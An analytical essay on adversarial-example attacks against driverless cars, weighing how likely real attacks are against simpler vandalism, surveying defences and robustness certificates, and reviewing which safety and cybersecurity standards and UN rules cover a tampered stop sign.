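Researchers often justify work on adversarial examples by describing an attacker who wants to make cars crash at a junction. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether such an attacker would bother with a crafted pattern. The attacker could knock the stop sign over, or cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign, without knowing any machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works against every detector, from every angle and in any light, while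 a sticker pattern takes skill to design and may not work on the network in the car.

Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't. Companies therefore have to build cars that can handle a missing sign, which should also make the cars hard to endanger by hiding one. A map that records the sign helps equally whether the sign has fallen or been hidden. Without such a map, removing the sign works at least as well for an attacker as the stickers.

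Gilmer and colleagues applied the same test to other scenarios. A driver who wants to avoid traffic camera fines, for example, would do better with fake mud on the number plate than with a pattern that fools only software, because a person may review the photo. They found real attackers in other fields, such as spammers, malware authors and people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally. These attackers profit when they succeed and can usually try again easily, whereas making a stranger's taxi crash brings no obvious profit.

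Evidence from computer security also suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concluded that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly found no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

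The argument is strongest for signs, which an attacker can cover with a bag. An attack that hides pedestrians from a car has no equally easy substitute. But someone who wants to hurt a particular person has other options. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that a gunman in Santa Monica walked up to a driverless taxi and shot two children inside it after an argument with them. Fooling the car's software would have been a much less reliable way to hurt them.

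### What a crafted pattern could add

A missing stop sign is obvious to drivers, so somebody will probably report it. Stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months, because people still recognise the sign and stop. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack can last longer and be easier to deny. It could also make a crash look like the car's error, which would help someone who wanted to damage the company's reputation.

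Designing a pattern takes skill, but someone without that skill may need only a printer to copy one. The 2018 paper includes a disagreement with part of its reasoning by Ian Goodfellow, one of its co-authors. He argued that the number of inputs that fool a network usually matters less than whether attackers can find such inputs easily, reuse them and transfer them to other models.

Transfer is a serious obstacle in practice. Doctored signs mostly failed on the four commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. They add that regular retraining can stop an attack from working.

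An attacker who finds a pattern that works could use it against thousands of vehicles. An odd sign might fool one human driver and not the next, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, as Waymo's did at freeway roadworks. The company could also correct the whole fleet with one update, although Waymo's school bus fix did not end the violations.

An update might not stop the attack either. In simulation, Sun and colleagues tested patterns designed on one version of the driving program TCP on two other versions with a different internal design. On each of four routes, the target car followed at least 79% of the attacker's chosen route.

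Sun and colleagues also describe a better reason for an attacker to use a pattern. Their attack uses a screen on a vehicle ahead to divert a car instead of crashing it. They suggest three possible targets: a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive vehicle. In all three cases, a crash could ruin the attacker's plan, and knocking over a stop sign wouldn't help.

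The diversion could also be hard to notice. The diverted cars averaged about 44 hard brakes per run, compared with 97 when they drove the same routes normally. They failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, but in both cases they had already stopped once behind the attacker's vehicle, so each failure looked like an ordinary rolling stop.

However, the attacker has to keep a large screen about 12 metres ahead of the car, and the attack was less reliable in heavy rain and in glare from a low sun. A taxi company that tracks its cars could notice one leaving its route. Blocking a car is much simpler. In San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's contact details, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm. Diverting a car would mainly appeal to someone who needed to get the victim to a secluded place without attracting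 attention.

### Attacks on record

People attack driverless cars fairly often, but with ordinary tools. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) describes a man accused of slashing the tyres of Waymo cars in San Francisco over three days. The cars' cameras recorded the slashing. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed Waymo windscreens and set cars on fire. Fortune (2025) reports that no riders or Waymo employees were hurt.

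A man in Denver has been pulling in front of Waymo cars to stop them, trapping them with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 eggings since the service began in September 2026. His motive is unclear. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the incidents cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total, and that the district attorney's office has not pressed charges because it found no damage.

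A traffic cone has the same effect as the patches that Wong and colleagues designed to stop cars in a simulator, but it is not an adversarial example, because the network recognises it correctly and the car is right to stop. The man in Denver didn't need to know anything about the car's network.

Researchers have fooled commercial products, including several drones and one of the four cars in the sign tests. *The Translucent Patch* describes an experiment that put plain coloured film over the camera lens of Tesla's driver assistance system. With red film, the system misclassified a stop sign, and with cyan film it classified a red traffic light as green. This is evidence that a product on sale could make dangerous mistakes, but the researchers had access to the camera and were not trying to hurt anyone.

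There appears to be no public record of anyone maliciously using an adversarial pattern against a driverless car in service. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. None involved a vehicle, and several were academic experiments. Apruzzese says in slides for a 2023 conference that he and his colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for evidence that real attackers compute gradients, and found none. Driverless fleets were much smaller then, so these searches are weak evidence about the years since.

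### Would an attack come to light?

Investigators would have a fair chance of discovering an attack that injured someone. The company would have to report the crash, the car would probably have video of it, and investigators could examine the sign. But they might still conclude that the network had made an ordinary mistake, especially if the attacker had used projected light instead of stickers.

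An attack that hurt nobody could easily go unrecorded. The Standing General Order would not cover a car that ran a doctored stop sign without hitting anything. If the attack fails, the company may never know that anyone tried. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found only 32 public reports of security incidents involving AI of any kind, even after combining earlier reports with new ones. The published accounts also left out details needed to investigate the attackers' motives.

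The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has carried out a long series of attacks that injured people, but weak evidence that nobody has tried. Waymo's more serious crashes are further evidence against such a series. In most of the ones Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind or while it was stopped, which hiding a stop sign or pedestrian would not normally cause. An attack that made a Waymo brake for no reason could cause a rear-end crash, but in half of the rear-end crashes the Waymo was already waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

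### What the injury rate can reveal

The effect of attacks on a fleet's crash rate depends on how many miles they affect and how dangerous those miles become:

harm per mile = (1 − a) · h₀ + a · h₁

Here a is the share of miles exposed to a working attack, h₀ is the ordinary rate of injury crashes, and h₁ is the rate under attack. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles can stand in for h₀. Nobody has measured h₁, so suppose it is 0.1 injury crashes per exposed mile.

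| Share of miles exposed | Injury crashes added per million miles | Total per million miles | Crashes added over 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.68 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.10 | 0.77 | 27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 271 |

Waymo had 183 injury crashes over that distance, and chance alone typically moves such a count by 13 or 14. Three extra crashes could not be distinguished from that variation, but 271 would more than double the total.

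The measured rate of 0.67 already includes any crashes that attacks have caused, so it puts an upper limit on how much harm attacks have done so far. Even if attacks had caused all 183 crashes, they could have affected only about one mile in 150,000 at the assumed h₁.

Miles driven without attacks don't limit what attackers could do next. Past driving is a reasonable guide to how often low sun and fallen branches will cause crashes, because these hazards are about as common one year as the next and occur regardless of a network's weaknesses. An attacker, however, looks for the worst case and can repeat it. Attacks may also start for reasons unrelated to driving, such as a labour dispute or a newly published pattern. The share of driving exposed to attacks could rise from zero to 1 in 100,000 within a week without any change to the cars.

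If 271 million miles had passed without an attack, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the attack rate at about one per 90 million miles. But the rule assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady rate. Attacks would not meet those conditions, because one success could inspire others and a determined attacker could carry out many in a day.

A small number of exposed miles would change the crash rate. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, according to Stumpf, so 1 in 100,000 of those is 40 miles. If each pass of a doctored sign counts as one exposed mile, a single sign that Waymo cars passed six times a day would add about four injury crashes a week, compared with the 2.7 that the whole fleet would normally have.

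Those crashes would probably not continue for long. At one injury for every ten passes, the first would typically happen within a few days, and the company would have video from the junction and could keep its cars away while somebody examined the sign. If a hundred such signs were put up on the same night, the cars would pass them 600 times in a day, which could cause about 60 injury crashes unless the company suspended its service first. The company could not have foreseen this danger from its record over the previous 271 million miles.

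### Possible attacks and probable ones

The figure of 60 crashes depends on unproven assumptions. The pattern would have to transfer to Waymo's network and keep working throughout the car's approach. Waymo's maps would have to lack all hundred signs. Someone would also have to want to injure strangers and choose this method over easier ones.

Multiplying these doubts together as if they were independent would be a mistake, because a skilled attacker with a similar car to test on could resolve several at once. But an attack can be possible at every step and still be unlikely. As Goodfellow commented in the 2018 paper, it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

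Overestimating the threat can make cars less safe. Making a network more resistant to attack often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the car then pays for this on every mile. Raff and colleagues worked out when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that ordinary errors and successful attacks are equally costly, and ignore the extra cost of training. The largest acceptable loss of accuracy is then

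z = A · p

where A is the accuracy of the ordinary network and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary network is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant network must be right at least 94.05% of the time. If only one input in 10 million is an attack, there is almost no room for any loss. One graph in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues compares an ordinary image classifier with a more resistant one, and the resistant one is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

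It is a poor assumption for cars that all missed detections do equal harm, since most hurt nobody, whereas an attacker can choose the ones that will. It is better to compare injury rates. With one mile in 10 million exposed to attack, a defence that stopped every attack would be worth having only if it raised the ordinary injury rate by less than about 1.5%. With one mile in 100,000 exposed, it would be worth having even if it doubled that rate. Whether to use such a defence therefore depends heavily on a guess about how often people will attack.

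The decision to keep driverless cars on the road depends less on that guess. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark, so attacks would have to add 3.1 per million to cancel the cars' advantage. For a fleet that drives four million miles a week, that is about 12 extra injury crashes a week, or about three with the lower IIHS figure for human drivers. Attacks on that scale would be hard to miss, and nothing like them has happened.

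Premise 4 is therefore weak on how likely attacks with crafted patterns are today, but stronger on how severe one could be, because so many cars share the same software. That is reason enough for manufacturers to analyse such attacks as a hazard, but it doesn't justify taking the cars off the road.

The evidence that simple obstruction threatens passengers is much stronger. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) describes people attacking cars with passengers trapped inside because the cautious software would not drive away. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already warned that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against". A company can't solve this just by making its cars less cautious, because a car that forced its way out of a crowd could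 run somebody over.

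## Defences, and what a proof of robustness covers

Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks also depends on how well it works. This is hard to measure, because a defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. A mathematical proof can avoid this problem, but only for the kinds of alteration it covers.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers show the network attacked images while it is still learning. For each training image, they run an attack that looks for the change, within a set limit, that makes the network's error largest. They then adjust the network to reduce its error on the altered image. Yan and Yin write the goal as

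min_θ E[ max_x′ L(f_θ(x′), y) ], with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the worst altered image x′ in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. The outer minimum is the engineer's problem, choosing weights that keep the loss low even on those images. E is the average over the training data.

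Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a multi-step gradient attack. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient calculations to each training step, which makes training much slower, but the trained network runs at normal speed.

The approximation also means that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since a better attack may find a worse x′. The limit ε is a more serious problem for cars, because a network that has learned to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker changes a few pixels completely. Engineers can train on stickers instead, but they have to guess which sizes, positions and patterns an attacker will use.

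### Looking for signs of an attack

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add software that looks for attacks. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, relied on the fact that adversarial patterns are often fragile. They copied each camera frame in coarser colours and ran an object detector on both versions. The two results should nearly match for an ordinary frame and differ a lot for an attacked one. Their method raised an alarm only if the difference stayed large over a series of frames, because a tracker ignores shorter attacks.

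That reasoning fails for a car without such a tracker. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. One attack blurred the camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 36, the score that two collisions with other vehicles would produce. An alarm that requires several bad frames in a row would not have detected this attack.

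Sahu and colleagues built a faster detector that compares three overlapping camera views and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. But they had trained it on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and the attackers did not know about the detector.

The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 unaltered samples, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as one in about 590 frames. At 20 frames a second, that is one false alarm about every 30 seconds, which would make a car that pulled over at every alarm useless.

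Other defences try to find an adversarial patch in the image and paint over it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences, most of this kind, using 94 patches, mostly designed to hide pedestrians. The table shows three of the defences. The detection score is average precision (maximum 100), averaged over 11 object detectors.

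| Defence | Detection score under attack | Time per image | If the attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – |
| SAC | 61 | 0.04 seconds | Easy to bypass |
| NutNet | 77 | 0.07 seconds | Vulnerable |
| PAD | 76 | About 30 seconds | Mostly holds |

PAD holds up best against informed attackers, but a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres while PAD processes one image. Zheng and colleagues think PAD resists attacks because its large, complex model makes gradients hard to calculate. This hinders today's attacks but doesn't guarantee protection, since an attacker may find a way to approximate the gradients.

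PAD also did worse than many of its rivals when the researchers printed 30 of the patches and photographed them from three to nine metres away. It found the patches, but it sometimes mistook people for patches. In a car, a defence that paints over a pedestrian in the image could cause an accident.

Defences that learn from examples can fail badly on unfamiliar patterns. Against one clothing pattern, the detection score with the defence SAC was 4. Retraining SAC on a wider variety of patches raised the score to 71, even though the new training data did not include that pattern either. The same retraining raised the score with another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22. More varied training data can therefore help a lot, but not reliably.

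### When the sensors disagree

A car with cameras, lidar and radar can check each sensor against the others and against its map, but it needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. If the car brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects a person, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. Braking only when both detect a person reverses this, so an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one. The first rule is the obvious choice for pedestrians, but it makes unnecessary stops easier to cause.

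Extra sensors do little good if nothing makes the car rely on them when another sensor fails. Transfuser and Interfuser both combine camera and lidar data inside a network, and Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras. When they blurred every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13, even though the lidar data were intact. The program had evidently not learned to fall back on lidar.

A milder response is to slow down when sensor readings conflict. Slowing from 30 to 15 mph cuts the distance a car needs for a hard stop from 15 metres to less than four. It also allows more time for new readings to resolve the conflict, and is less likely than an emergency stop to cause a rear-end crash. On a fast road, though, slowing down is risky, and an attacker could trigger it. The rule also does nothing when the readings don't conflict, as with a doctored stop sign, which the lidar can't read.

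Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the network's driving commands, so its results give some idea of how much caution helps. It scored 70 with one frame in 11 blurred, about twice Transfuser's score, but only 1.5 with every frame blurred. Even without an attack, its caution led to needless stops, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route. These results come from a single 1.1-kilometre route, and Interfuser did better under some attacks than under none, so only the large differences are meaningful.

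### A guarantee from random noise

A cleverer attack might defeat any of the defences described so far. Certified robustness rules out such attacks, within limits, by proving that no alteration to the input below a certain size can change the network's prediction.

The simplest method to apply to a large network is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small alteration can't easily overturn this vote, because noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original. Yan and Yin give the size of alteration, R, below which the winning label can't change:

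R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label.
- pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

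The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image.

Suppose that σ = 0.5, and that 90% of noisy copies get the label "stop sign" and 10% get "speed limit". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. A sticker covering 50 × 50 pixels changes 7,500 of them. If each changes by 0.5, the size of the alteration is √(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43, nearly 70 times the certified radius. Even changing only two values by 0.5 each is an alteration of size 0.71, which the certificate does not cover.

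Adding more noise can't raise the certified radius to 43. With the same vote, σ would have to be about 34, which is 34 times the difference between black and white, and nothing of the picture would be left.

Making more copies doesn't help enough either. The software can only estimate pA from a sample. Even if 10,000 copies all got the same label, they would show with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 1.6. Classifying that many copies of each frame, at 20 frames a second, would take 200,000 classifications a second.

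Randomised smoothing guarantees protection against faint changes spread over the whole image. Such changes rarely survive being printed and photographed outdoors, so the guarantee is weakest against the attacks that work best on the road.

### Certificates for stickers

A sticker can change pixels by any amount, but it covers only part of the image. Certificates for patches rely on this limit. PatchCleanser, a widely used method, covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to photographs of German road signs. They used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one would completely cover a square patch of a given size anywhere in the image.

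The software classifies the image with each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, for each answer that differs from the majority, it keeps the first mask in place and tries a second mask in every possible position. If the answer never changes, the software accepts it. If every such answer changes, the software uses the majority answer.

There are 666 ways to place one or two of the masks. If the network labels a clean image correctly in all 666 cases, no single patch of that size can change the final answer. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so the image with that mask is the same as a clean image with that mask. The network therefore labels it correctly, and continues to do so whatever second mask the software adds. If another mask gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes correct when the second mask covers the patch.

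Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8% of the signs with an ordinary network. The masks often hid the symbol in the middle, and a 30 sign and an 80 sign look the same without their digits. Training the network on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. The patch covered 2.4% of the image.

An ordinary network misread 0.8% of unaltered signs, while the specially trained network with the defence misread 6.3%. When the researchers added real adversarial patches, the ordinary network read 76.6% of signs correctly and the defended one 85.7%. On these figures, the defence would reduce the total number of misread signs only if more than about 38% of signs had patches. Even if patches fooled the ordinary network every time, that threshold would be about 6%.

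The guarantee is also limited to one square patch, whereas the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues used several separate stickers. It applies to images in which the sign has already been found and cropped. It may also need 666 runs of the network per sign per frame, or about 13,000 runs a second for each sign at 20 frames a second. All the patches in the experiment were digital.

The 60% figure comes from test images whose correct labels the researchers knew. A car approaching a sign doesn't have the correct label or a clean photo to check against, so it can't tell whether the sign is one of the 60%. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this by certifying images that may already contain a patch.

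Researchers usually test certificates on patches that cover 1% to 3% of an ordinary photograph, according to *CertMask* (2025). The 50 × 50 sticker in the smoothing example covers 5%. Researchers can certify against larger patches if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports certifying 29.9% to 57.3% of samples against patches 96 pixels wide. It guarantees only that the correct label stays among the network's few highest-scoring ones, which is not enough for a planner that has to choose between stopping and driving on.

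Finding objects in a whole scene is harder than labelling a cropped picture. Zheng and colleagues included two certified defences in their comparison. Against one strong hiding attack on the detector YOLO v3, the better of the two, ObjectSeeker, raised the detection score from 32 to 69, while the uncertified NutNet raised it to 87. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches. NutNet protected better against this attack, but only a proof gives any assurance about attacks that nobody has tried.

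### Checking every possible input

Formal verification works through the network's arithmetic. Suppose two pixel values a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron calculates 2a − b. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A verification program carries such ranges through every layer. If the score for "stop sign" is always higher than the others, the program has proved that no allowed change can alter the label. The ranges tend to become too wide after a few layers because they don't record how the values depend on each other. The program then splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

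In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verification programs did on the main contest's 3,373 problems. The winner solved 3,164 within the time limits, proving that the required property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 1,182. But the organisers and participants chose problems that current programs had some hope of solving.

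The report also gives results for image networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The permitted change is the maximum amount by which any pixel value may differ from the original, measured in steps of 1/255 of the full range.

| Images | Permitted change | Correct without attack | Proved correct under any permitted change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
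|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of eight steps is barely visible, but after the network was trained to withstand it, the network misclassified more than 40% of ordinary images. A driving network with that error rate would be more dangerous than the attacks it was trained to resist.

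The contest included problems closer to driving. Three traffic-sign networks had 0.9 to 1.8 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1. Another problem used a cut-down version of YOLO v2 on images of 52 × 52 pixels. A full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. Size alone isn't an absolute barrier, since one network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but that network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel.

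Verification programs can also contain mistakes. The fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

Progress could be fast, since a two-person team built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Even with faster programs, researchers would still have to state what to prove. They can easily write a formula that limits each pixel's change to two steps, but it is hard to write one that covers any stop sign with any graffiti, in any weather.

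### From the network to the vehicle

Even if a company could prove that its network recognises every stop sign in every frame, whatever anyone sticks on the sign, the car might still fail to stop. The planner might brake too late, or another network might choose a bad path.

A certificate for the image network does not cover weaknesses in later stages, such as path prediction. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran networks on a full-size Audi to predict its path from 97 numbers describing its motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. Without an attack, the predictions were within about eight centimetres of the real path. Changing each number by at most 0.05, which means five centimetres for the position of another vehicle, moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres. The predictions never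 steered the car, and an attacker would normally have to break into its computer to make such precise changes.

A proof about a vehicle's behaviour has to cover its movement as well as its network. Such proofs exist for very small systems. In one set of problems in the verification contest, the task is to determine whether a controlled system stays within its safety limits from every starting state in a given range. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe each system. A proof for a busy street would need a far larger description, including some model of what the pedestrians might do.

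A car can be safe even if its neural network has no robustness certificate. In tests by Wong and colleagues, a GPS rule kept a car driven by the program TCP in its lane even when the network's aim was as wrong as any attack could make it. This didn't require knowing which images could fool the network or how large an alteration it could withstand.

Engineers can use the same approach for other failures, by assuming that one network gives the worst possible output and checking what the rest of the car does. Lidar can detect a pedestrian that the cameras miss, and the car's memory of a sign it saw earlier can help in the same way, even if nobody designed it as a defence. But the car can compensate only if it has another source of the information that the fooled network got wrong, and for a temporary stop sign it may have none.

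## What standards and approval rules require

A company that relies on a map, a GPS rule or a second sensor to keep a fooled network from causing a crash may still have to convince someone that this works. Calling a car "certified" can refer to three different arrangements, and who the company must convince depends on which one is meant.

A company can follow a voluntary standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and may pay an outside assessor to confirm that it did. In the European Union, Japan, South Korea and many other places, a government authority must also approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall later if something is wrong.

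UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires approval authorities to have staff who understand risk assessment for cars. It gives three voluntary standards as examples of what those staff should know.

### An altered stop sign under each standard

Standards sort the causes of accidents into categories, but malicious tampering with a road sign is hard to categorize. For example, someone could put stickers like the ones Eykholt and colleagues designed on a stop sign, and a driverless car could mistake it for a speed limit sign and drive through the junction. That person would have acted maliciously without touching the car, its software or its network connection.

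ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation comes up, and whether a driver could still control the car. For the highest rating, the usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. The standard would cover a faulty camera chip that made the car miss a sign, but not stickers on the sign that fool the network, because every component still works as its makers intended. Someone could argue that the network's weakness is a design fault, but the evidence ISO 26262 calls for concerns failing chips and coding errors and would not reveal that weakness.

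ISO 21448 fills part of this gap. It covers hazards that arise when a system hasn't broken down but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. A company has to look for conditions that trigger such failures, test the car in those it knows about, and argue that the ones it hasn't found are rare enough. Graffiti on a stop sign is one such condition. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so stickers placed on the sign at random are in scope, while stickers placed by calculation to fool the network may not be. The car's cameras record much the same thing in both cases, but tests with random graffiti are weak evidence of how the network will handle stickers designed to fool it.

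ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of those two safety standards to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It covers wrong or inadequate outputs from AI components, and the training data, tests and arguments that should keep those outputs from causing harm. Reading "stop" as "speed limit 45" is a wrong output, so the specification covers the network's weakness whatever caused the error. Tests of how a sign network responds to stickers probably fit best under this specification. It is less useful for estimating how likely an attack is, because it builds on the two safety standards rather than the cybersecurity standard.

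Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out the possible routes, and rate each route by how feasible it is and how much harm it would do. Feasibility depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. The standard covers the functions of a car's electronic systems as well as their parts, so sign recognition can qualify as something to protect.

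The rating for a road sign altered with stickers could take almost any value, because designing a sticker pattern is much harder than copying one. An engineer who rates only the difficulty of designing a pattern will underestimate the risk once somebody publishes one that works.

### The cybersecurity rule that governments enforce

UN Regulation 155 matters more than the voluntary standards because an authority must refuse approval to a vehicle that doesn't comply. It defines cybersecurity as protection against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which seems to exclude road signs. An annex lists more than 60 examples of attacks that every manufacturer must consider, but none of them is an altered road sign. The table shows the closest examples.

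| Listed threat | Listed mitigation | How it fits a stickered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | Check that messages are authentic | A stop sign has no digital signature to check |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Fits a laser aimed at a lidar better than stickers |
| Manipulating what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near the gearbox | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attacker needs no access to the car |

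The annex's most useful advice for this case appears, oddly, under tampering with a vehicle's monitoring systems. It suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors. A car does something similar when it checks its camera data against a map.

The list is only a minimum. Manufacturers must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that also covers "any other relevant risk", and if a listed mitigation isn't good enough, they must find another. They have to test their security measures before approval, and the authority tests a sample of them on a vehicle. Whether a manufacturer needs evidence about altered signs could therefore depend on how strict the authority is. Authorities have to share their methods, and if they can't agree, a UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation, so one authority could raise the question for all of them.

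### Does the sign fall between the standards?

The American standard UL 4600 focuses on whether the product is safe rather than on a particular cause of harm. It requires a company to write a safety case and have independent assessors examine it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 leaves the details of security engineering to other standards, but the altered sign is still in scope because a company can't honestly claim that its car is acceptably safe at junctions while ignoring a known way to make it run stop signs. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so the company decides how much evidence is enough, and the assessors can object.

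For a sign altered with stickers, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover the network's weakness, ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 can cover the attacker, and UL 4600 covers the result. But a gap remains in the evidence, because no clause requires a test with an altered sign. A safety team can treat the stickers as a security matter, a security team can dismiss them because nobody broke into anything, and an assessor who disagrees with both has no requirement to cite.

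Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, and it makes no exception for physical ones, such as those made with paint. But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's type-approval laws. The Act requires only that the European Commission take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

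Such a requirement would belong in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles and already obliges manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks. "Taking into account" is a weak duty, so how far Article 15 applies to robotaxis depends on what the European Commission puts in the vehicle rules.

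### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, which will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and is not binding by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it, and can explain in writing if it decides it can't.

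Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it would take effect in about a month.

The rules apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. They require four main things of a manufacturer:

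- A safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and reducing risks over the whole life of the product, which auditors inspect.
- A safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- Credible tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. A company that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is accurate enough.
- Monitoring after the cars are on the road, with reports to the authorities and a recorder on board for safety-related data.

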